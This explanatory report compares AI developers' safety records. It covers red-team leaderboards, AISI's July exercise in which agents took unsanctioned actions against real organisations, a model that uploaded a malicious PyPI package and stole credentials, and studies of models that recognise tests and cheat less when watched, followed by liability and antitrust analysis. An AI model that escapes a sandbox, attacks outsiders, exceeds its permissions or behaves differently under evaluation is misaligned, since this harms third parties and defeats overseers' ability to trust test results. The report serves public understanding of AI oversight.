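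1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰ ≈ 51% for Astra

1 − (1 − 0.057)⁵⁰ ≈ 95% for Neon

Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a fourfold difference against casual misuse can shrink to less than twofold against a persistent attacker.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has ties to companies it tests. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and it is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's poor result on prompt injection suggests the partnership hasn't led Gray Swan to score it favorably. Still, IIHS has no such ties to carmakers.

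*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four developers by measuring how much it would cost an attacker to defeat each one's safeguards under identical conditions. Two developers' safeguards held up, and the other two's were cheap to defeat. Testers can detect gaps that large without many runs.

### The UK institute's July test

Developers give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, unusual access by letting it test models with some safety filters switched off. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking exercise on two simulated computer networks, some of the AI agents began to act against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the most serious attempts failed and its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

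AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. These counts alone don't rank the models, because the models had different numbers of runs and some runs contained several actions. Both of Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
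|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally prone to this and the runs were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time. Ranking firms usually takes far more cases, such as the 68 accidents needed to detect a twofold difference, but this gap is about sevenfold, and larger gaps take fewer cases to detect.

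The runs weren't independent, however. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found the messages. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. If the nine Mythos runs amount to two or three independent events, luck could easily explain the difference.

The five models with no incidents may not be safer either. If they shared the 44 runs equally, each had about nine. A model that misbehaved in 28% of runs, more often than Mythos 5 did, would still have a 5% chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

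The set-up also influenced the result. Faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to wrongly believe that it could only solve the exercise by going beyond it. AISI had given agents internet access so they could download tools, and OpenAI points out that nobody told them what they could and couldn't do with it. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but AISI also names it as a possible cause. Still, AISI says some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

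Mythos 5 did this more often than Sol in this exercise, but that doesn't show that OpenAI is a safer company than Anthropic. AISI tested both models in configurations that the public can't buy, as if IIHS had removed a car's airbags to test its frame.

### Two tests, opposite answers

In September AISI tested three OpenAI models for similar behaviour, this time using a language model to simulate everything the agents touched, so that no real system was at risk. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the instructions asked the models only to complete a hacking exercise, and that AISI switched off Astra's cyber filters. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-bounds targets in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

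Astra's 29.2% and Mythos 5's 21% are not comparable, because AISI counted completed attacks in the simulation and any unsanctioned action in the July exercise. The simulation included no Anthropic model, so it can only compare OpenAI's models with each other.

Even that ranking is disputed. In the system card, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning it behaves more as its makers intend. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

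Both results could be right, since Astra may behave better in ordinary coding and worse in a hacking exercise. It is also a better hacker, so it may complete more of the attacks it begins. In a later AISI test, Sol failed every attempt to break into a simulated company network, while Astra succeeded in every run it finished, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It is also unclear how to score a model that asks for permission before attacking, as Astra often did and Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

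The network test score is easy to misread. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, although AISI had expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026. But AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers only OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled, so the result shows how much damage the model could do if the safeguards failed. A developer with a weak model and no safeguards would look safer on this test than one with a highly capable model and excellent safeguards.

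### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution while the tests ran. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, for example because the test data looks artificial.

In a 2025 study, researchers showed nine models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones.

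An informal experiment suggests that recognising a test changes some models' behaviour more than others', which can affect how they rank. The pseudonymous peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task that was easy to cheat on. Adding one line to tell the model that it was in a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut the newer Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, and the older Fable 5.1's from 57% to 53%. The older model cheated 1.7 times as often as the newer one without the line and 7.6 times as often with it.

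This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 had also looked far more honest than Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, on peralice's wider set of tests, but on closer inspection the two seemed to lie and exploit weak grading about equally often.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), by the OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen, compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in comparable real coding work. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

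Much of the difference seems to come from what the models thought the test measured. Those that guessed correctly passed 61.3% of the time. Those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions passed only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they treated a genuine warning as a trick. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured did. The added line may have had such an effect on Fable 5.2 because it mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour.

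Testers can't easily correct for any of this. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect, and could deliberately underperform on some. The most encouraging finding is OpenAI's report that models that did better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. That is the closest thing in AI to the evidence linking crash grades to deaths, but it covers six models and one kind of behaviour in one company's coding tool, so it can't show that the test would rank OpenAI correctly against Anthropic or Google.

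### Do ratings change what people buy?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate for AI like the one Duong and Scott made for IIHS awards, so we can only guess how safety ratings affect AI customers. Kolter hopes that Gray Swan's tracker will start a "race to the top". That is most plausible where the customers are businesses that download an open model and run it themselves, since no developer monitors the model for them and they would bear much of the damage if an attacker took control of it.

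There is little public evidence so far that buyers are pressing AI developers to be safer. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. The companies would have had more reason to keep these promises if many customers had been choosing developers by them. This is weak evidence that buyers apply little pressure, because the promises concerned disasters and customers might still care about ordinary faults.

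AI models also change too quickly for most ratings. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face and AISI's July exercise. Gray Swan's tracker lists reports on five new models dated between 10 and 18 November. A three-month-old grade may describe a model that has already been replaced, while an IIHS award applies to a car that stays much the same for the whole model year.

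### Why incident lists can't settle it

Counting real accidents would avoid the problem of artificial tests, but it isn't clear what counts as an accident. AISI's July exercise could be counted as one security incident, ten runs or 19 actions. Among public collections, the AI Incident Database includes alleged near-harms, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, calls an event an incident only if it led to harm.

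Like reports of drug side effects, the lists also leave out exposure, meaning how much people use each product. Even a count of each company's requests wouldn't fully solve this, because a request can be anything from a question about spelling to a task that keeps an agent working for ten hours. Many people also use a model through another company's app and may not know whose model it is when something goes wrong.

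Companies that look harder for safety problems find more of them. Reporting those problems openly can make a developer's record look worse, as with airlines' near-miss reports. The unsanctioned actions at AISI took place between 25 and 28 July, and staff discovered them only when a general security alarm detected unusual data leaving the network. A laboratory without that alarm might have reported nothing. AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

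Reporting of AI incidents may improve. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a US government task force, assigned an official to set up ways of reporting them (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). New audit laws may also help. For a fair ranking, developers would have to report the same kinds of incident and how much people had used each model, as Waymo reports the miles its cars drive.

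### Everyday harms and disasters

With such figures, people could quickly rank developers on common faults. If one model cheats in 4% of tasks and another in 8%, about 570 tasks for each would produce the 68 cases of cheating between them needed to tell them apart. Popular systems probably handle that many tasks in seconds. Everyday harms also leave victims who can complain or sue. The same month, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors.

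No AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, so developers can't be compared by counting such catastrophes. If one developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year and another had a 2 in 1,000 chance, the two together would take more than 22,000 years, on average, to cause 68.

Near misses such as the July exercise are the obvious substitute, and AISI says that in several cases only an alert person stopped an agent from succeeding. But a developer's record on common faults may be a poor guide to its record on rare ones. Astra looked safer than Sol in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, but it attacked outsiders more often in AISI's simulation.

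## What ties AI developers together, and who pays for the harm they cause?

A crash at one airline can ground another that flies the same aircraft. AI developers each train their own models, so a fault in OpenAI's doesn't disable Anthropic's. But they buy chips from the same manufacturers, rent computers from the same cloud companies and use much of the same free software. In the summer of 2026 it also emerged that four of them had hired the same small firm to test how well their models could hack.

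### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Developers train their models on specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes, and they rent much of their computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion of computing commitments with partners that include Amazon and Google, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). These ties mostly expose developers to shared outages. A power failure at a large data centre could stop several companies' products without making any of them more dangerous.

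The ties also affect what a rival gains from an accident. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%. Both companies also sell AI of their own. If a scandal cut Anthropic's value by $200 billion, Google would lose about $26 billion on its shares, and it would come out ahead only if the customers who left Anthropic added more than that to the value of Google's own business. A competitor with no stake would gain from any customer who switched to it.

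The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, studied these partnerships in 2024. The study was about how they affected competition, not about safety, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

### Software that everyone downloads

Programmers around the world install free software from PyPI, a public registry for the Python language. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package there during a hacking exercise. The exercise included a fictional company whose instructions told new staff to install a package that didn't exist, so Mythos 5 created one with that name, expecting the company's computers to download it.

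The package stayed on the real PyPI registry for about an hour before PyPI's defences removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model collected the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems, although it had no prior information that the company existed.

Any company that installs new packages automatically, including another AI developer, could have been among the 15. An airline's crash rarely damages a competitor's aircraft, but a mistake in one AI company's test can affect its competitors' computers through software they share. Hugging Face creates a similar risk, because someone who breaks into it could tamper with files that many companies download.

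### One tester for four developers

Irregular, a start-up in Tel Aviv with about 35 to 45 employees, asks AI models to carry out cyberattacks in closed environments and scores how well they do. The Indian Express's *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* says the firm sometimes sets impossible tasks and scores the techniques a model tries. The models are allowed to do whatever they need to, because the target is supposed to be imaginary and the machines offline.

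In the spring of 2026 some of the machines were online, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding with Irregular. In one exercise, the made-up target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude couldn't reach the made-up company, found the real one, and extracted credentials and several hundred rows of data.

Irregular's test environment was behind four of the five disclosures below, but not the break-in at Hugging Face.

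| Developer | Whose test | What the models did | Public from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | its own | escaped through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Irregular's | entered the systems of three organisations | 30 July |
| Meta | Irregular's | hacked an outside service | early August |
| OpenAI | Irregular's | hacked a website that shared its name with a made-up target | August |
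| Google | Irregular's | entered three companies' systems | 18 September |

In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reports that Irregular has confirmed that the four cases involving its tests were one issue, and argues that they are therefore better evidence about managing suppliers than about what the models can do. They certainly aren't four independent pieces of evidence that developers are losing control. But we would expect a person who strayed outside an exercise to notice, and the models differed in whether they noticed and what they did next. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet but then convinced itself otherwise, partly because the date on the machines was 2026. A newer Anthropic model stopped, but only after breaking in.

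Sharing a tester exposed AI developers to the same fault, but it also helped the warning reach them. Anthropic started checking its records on 23 July because of what had happened at OpenAI. It looked through 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told the other developers before the end of the month. Meta learned of its case this way, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. The whole process took about ten days. By contrast, a warning about the kind of valve failure that occurred at Three Mile Island had led to no action for a year and a half before the accident.

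The public learned of Google's case seven weeks after Anthropic's. When Martin (2026) asked Irregular whether other clients were affected, a spokesperson wouldn't say (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). OpenAI and Anthropic have kept working with Irregular. They may not have had much choice, because few firms can do this sort of testing.

### Did the Hugging Face breach hurt OpenAI's rivals?

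OpenAI's agents carried out the July break-in without help from a shared contractor, so it is the best available test of whether one developer's accident becomes a problem for the others.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations two days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's accident prompted Anthropic to search its own records, but it stopped because of what it found there, so only part of the disruption counts as spillover. OpenAI paused its testing too. The breach set off a petition in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help slow the most advanced development, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it. OpenAI's Sam Altman didn't, but said the industry might have to slow down.

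Regulators turned to the whole industry. On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it had opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies during the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). In October it demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about recent safety incidents, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and also covered marketing material, and the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The investigation also covers METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents. A federal task force has ordered every AI company to report safety incidents immediately, and members of both parties in Congress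 have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models.

Axios reported that the FTC had started its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. If so, the inquiry was not purely spillover from the breach, which could at most have widened it or sped it up. The FTC also had reasons to investigate Anthropic itself, including the three break-ins and a false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. By contrast, an airline affected by a competitor's crash has usually had no incident of its own at the time.

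The reactions of investors and customers are harder to measure. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in July, so researchers can't repeat the share-price studies they have done on airlines. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. They closed 17% above the offer price on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The buyers knew about the incidents, but the offer price presumably already allowed for them.

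Anthropic's revenue also kept growing. It reached $33.2 billion in the nine months to 30 September, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Most of those nine months came before the breach, so the monthly figures are more informative. Mint reports that annualised revenue rose from $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion at the end of October, an increase of 14%.

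That rules out a general flight from AI, but not a smaller loss. If fear had reduced Anthropic's business by 2% that month, the company would have grown by 16% without it, and nobody outside could have told the difference. Air travel is a fairly steady business, so researchers in Taiwan could detect a 5% fall in demand for the airlines that hadn't crashed. Anthropic may also have picked up customers from OpenAI, and separating the two effects would take weekly usage figures from both companies. Share prices are no easier to interpret, because AI shares had already weakened over the cost of data centres, rising debt and the departure of Nvidia's chief executive.

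So far the visible harm to rivals has been legal and regulatory, with no sign of lost customers. Anthropic warned in its filing for the share sale that the FTC investigation could bring substantial costs and force changes to its models. In this respect AI developers look more like the nuclear utilities of 1979, which were hurt through their regulator, than like airlines.

### Lawsuits and new laws

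A company that an AI agent breaks into will probably turn first to its own insurer. Standard cyber policies cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible, as the law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains in an analysis of the Hugging Face attack. The developer's own cyber policy, by contrast, won't automatically cover an attack on somebody else. Its professional-liability policy will generally require a wrongful act by the company, which may be difficult to show when the agent chose the target.

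Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself against a claim by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has taken a similar position. He pointed to logs of the systems following instructions and said that companies should answer for the harm their chatbots do.

Most of the American suits over injuries concern chatbots rather than agents. The most important ruling so far came in the case of Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot from Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's replies were protected speech. Garcia had also sued Google, and both companies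 agreed to settle in January 2026. No jury decided the case, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

In another case, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide. The company denies responsibility. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 also say that ChatGPT harms minors. A coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models that could cause a catastrophe. The coalition will probably struggle in court, because US courts usually require an injury that has already happened. A 1996 law known as Section 230 has long shielded American websites from suits over what their users post. It may protect AI companies less, because their systems help write the content.

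Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers that publish technical details about their models from some suits over professionals' use of AI.

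The European Union has already chosen strict liability for defective AI products. Its new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants have to prove a defect, damage and a link between the two, but not carelessness. If the technology makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it when the claimant shows that it is likely. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive with similar disclosure rights, but dropped it in 2025.

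The new law lets individuals claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. It exempts free software supplied outside a business. Companies cannot claim, so one in Hugging Face's position would get nothing. European families with a case like Garcia's would therefore have a clearer route to compensation than businesses that AI agents have broken into.

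### What insurers will cover

*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that some specialist AI insurers, which have policies to sell, think the largest AI companies already face potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The cover on offer is far smaller. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, insures against errors by AI models up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth."

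Ordinary business insurance is meanwhile getting narrower. The National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three optional clauses on generative AI from Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI from a company's general liability policy. Of the other two, one excludes only advertising claims and the other only harm from products. The clauses came out in January 2026, so the Hugging Face breach can't have caused them, but Verisk is now considering another for AI agents.

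A clause like this applies whichever developer's model a business uses, so choosing a safer one wouldn't restore its cover. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that excluding AI would be a backward step and that it would steer clients away from those that did. Marsh makes its money by finding cover for clients, so its objection was to be expected.

Other insurers are selling policies written for AI. Cowbell plans to offer one to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. It would pay when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without approval, exposes data or runs up a huge computing bill. Insurers often test the AI in simulations before they price such a policy. If they charged less for models that did well, customers would have a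 reason to choose those models, much as car insurers reward safer cars. Insurers would first need tests that the models don't recognise as tests.

Several AI companies have signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, under which staff can report safety problems. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, thinks an insurer could sometimes use such a report to deny executives the insurance that protects them personally against lawsuits. Executives who knew this would want to fix the problem quickly, but they might also prefer that staff not report it in writing.

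### Disasters bigger than the company

The largest AI developers can pay for a lot of harm. Anthropic raised $107 billion in November, more than enough to pay for a $50 billion accident. Liability should therefore affect how careful they are about accidents of that size.

Suppose a careless release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the harm is $10 trillion and the expected cost is $10 billion a year. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so its owners' expected loss is at most $2 billion a year. That is too little to justify a $5 billion precaution, even though the precaution would be worth it for everyone else.

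The victims would do even worse than this suggests, because most of a developer's value rests on expected future sales. After a disaster its shares would collapse, leaving little to divide. The threat of damages may therefore deter a large developer somewhat even when it couldn't compensate anybody. It deters smaller developers less. Irregular has raised about $80 million in total, so someone with a billion-dollar claim over one of its tests would have to pursue its clients instead.

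*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law already constrains AI developers more than they assume. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat company negligent for not carrying a radio, although most tugboats didn't have one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it would have saved. By the same reasoning, a court could judge an AI company by what is reasonable rather than by what its competitors do. A US government guide to managing AI risk tells companies to have a plan for halting a system whose risks are unacceptable. Kierans and colleagues think a developer without one may already be in breach of its duty of care. No court has tested this, and a disaster would still have to happen before anyone could sue.

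For the future, the paper proposes a bargain based on the Price-Anderson Act, the American nuclear liability law. A federal body would certify developers that documented their risks thoroughly and let independent safety boards stop development. In return, the law would cap their liability for an accident. One of the paper's authors works at Hugging Face, though it was written before the breach.

A liability cap would make certification attractive, but it would also widen the gap between what a disaster costs and what the company pays. Safety would then depend heavily on how good the certifiers were. Certification would also be voluntary, whereas a nuclear reactor can't run without a licence. Kierans and colleagues adopt Price-Anderson's cap but leave out its pool, which gave the utilities a reason to inspect each other.

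In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability, compulsory insurance and extra damages after small accidents that could have been much worse. If the carelessness in the example above also caused a minor accident about once every ten years, a court could add $100 billion to the damages each time. The company would then bear the full $10 billion a year on average, while it was still able to pay.

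The sums would be hard to defend in court, because a judge would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation, or $9 million for a $1 million accident. Congress might avoid this limit by writing the charge into a statute, but a court probably could not do so alone.

In a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Cristian Trout argued for strict but limited liability with compulsory insurance. Insurers would then inspect AI developers, as nuclear insurers inspect power plants. But nobody sells $10 billion of cover today, so if a law required that much, the money would have to come from the government or the developers themselves. Some people in the industry want a government backstop. Unless the government charged riskier developers more, a backstop would leave taxpayers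 with the bill and give developers less reason to be careful.

A pool looks more affordable. If five developers matched the nuclear industry's $15.8 billion pool, each would owe about $3.2 billion after an accident, or roughly two weeks of Anthropic's revenue. The developer at fault would bear a fifth of the cost, compared with about 1% for a nuclear operator with one reactor, so pooling would weaken its incentive to prevent accidents less. The pool would cover less than 0.2% of a $10 trillion disaster. It would be more useful for accidents in the tens of billions, and for giving each company a financial reason to find out how its competitors test their models.

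## Do AI developers compete on safety now, and may they agree not to?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it said the model was harder to trick with prompt injection than any other leading model, citing a test by Gray Swan, the company that now runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker. Based on its own tests, Anthropic also said it suspected that Opus 4.5 was the best-aligned model from any developer. Airlines avoid claiming to be safer than each other.

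### Racing to the top

Anthropic hopes to start what it calls a race to the top, in which developers have to compete to build the safest systems. When one company adopted a good practice, customers and job applicants would ask its rivals why they hadn't, and the rivals would copy it. The first company would then have to find something new to stay ahead.

Rivals have copied Anthropic at least once. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stronger safeguards as its models became able to do more harm. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had also asked developers for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example may not have been their main reason.

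On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Its first proposal, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, is that developers let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access much like an employee's, to check safety practices and report incidents as they happen. Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic promised to let evaluators in whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Altman also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

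This looks like the race Anthropic wanted, but the companies were more likely trying to appeal to governments and their own employees, who were both alarmed after the Hugging Face breach, than to customers. Few people choose a chatbot based on who inspects its developer.

The evaluators may also be less independent than bank supervisors, whom a bank can't hire or replace. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, claims that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. It adds that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.

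### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have also written down when they might lower their standards. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it wouldn't make severe harm meaningfully more likely.

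Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace.

Both policies are forms of the conditional cooperation that Askell and colleagues described. A threat to lower standards if a rival does might even deter the rival from lowering its own. Suppose that dropping a safeguard would earn a developer an extra $300 million a year, but only while its competitor kept the same safeguard, and would cost it $50 million in lost trust. If the competitor also dropped the safeguard immediately, the developer would lose $50 million. If the competitor took six months, the developer would gain $100 million.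 OpenAI promised to check carefully before lowering its standards, which is responsible but weakens the threat.

The threat also has no effect on a rival that never had the safeguard, and in that case the clause only allows OpenAI to do less on safety.

### What developers do together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and flaws in their safeguards. They keep most of this confidential, as airlines do with the data they give ASIAS.

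That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) calls the exercise "first-of-its-kind". Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, which prevented many mistakes but made the models less useful. Airlines share data on the understanding that nobody will publish comparisons, whereas these two companies published comparisons that named each other's products, including some results that were unflattering to the company reporting them.

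Felstead suggests the developers may have tested only released models because testing unreleased ones could have attracted regulators' attention. In a shared test of an unreleased model, a competitor would learn what was coming and perhaps when.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone and called for an international framework for slowing AI development. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

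On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed an accord with President Trump. According to *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post by AI Central, the 308-word accord asks each company to monitor its models' capabilities, give an internal team the power to check them, submit to an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. It names no auditors, sets no deadlines and has no penalties. AI Central points out that the signatories already did most of what the accord asks, and that several had spent September asking for stricter rules.

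| Kind of restraint | Examples among AI developers |
|---|---|
| Staying silent about rivals' safety | None; developers publish comparisons that name rivals' models |
| Sharing safety data | The Frontier Model Forum agreement; the 2025 joint tests; Irregular's warnings to its clients |
| Setting joint standards | The White House accord, in a weak form |
| Agreeing to limit or slow a product | No announced agreement; the petition asks governments for one, and Amodei's essay proposes coordination |

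### The carmakers who waited for each other

The legal worry about the last kind of restraint goes back to cars. Time reported that the US government encouraged carmakers to work together on pollution controls in the 1950s and 1960s. In the smog case, the Justice Department accused them of cooperating to impede those controls. Besides the companies it sued, it named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators. It also alleged a conspiracy to end competition in buying patents from outsiders, according to the opinion on vLex. Normally, an inventor could offer a device to Ford if GM turned it down. If the carmakers bought patents only on terms they had agreed on together, the inventor had in effect one customer.

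California's rules gave carmakers a reason not to want anyone to invent a workable exhaust control. Under a 1960 law, exhaust controls became compulsory on new cars once the state had certified two workable devices, so a carmaker that invented one would have helped bring in a requirement for itself and the rest of the industry. The carmakers said they couldn't fit controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 California certified four devices from outside companies, and the carmakers then found they could meet the requirement on the 1966 models.

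A shared understanding about safety can protect companies from having to improve. If no company moves first, nobody can prove that a safer product is possible, so regulators have no grounds to require one and customers can't buy one. Some of the work may really be joint research, and everyone involved can sincerely describe the whole arrangement that way.

The court entered the settlement as a judgment on 29 October 1969 under the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, as the Justice Department's copy shows. It cost the carmakers little, since they admitted nothing, paid no fines and didn't have to spend more on pollution research. Twenty-two states, along with cities and individuals, brought their own suits, but a court dismissed them, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). In 1981 the Justice Department chose not to renew the restrictions.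 According to Environmental Law Reporter, a judge approved this and then withdrew the approval because the department hadn't published the explanation of competitive effects that the law required.

### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or jointly limit output, are illegal per se, which means a court doesn't consider the companies' reasons for making them. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

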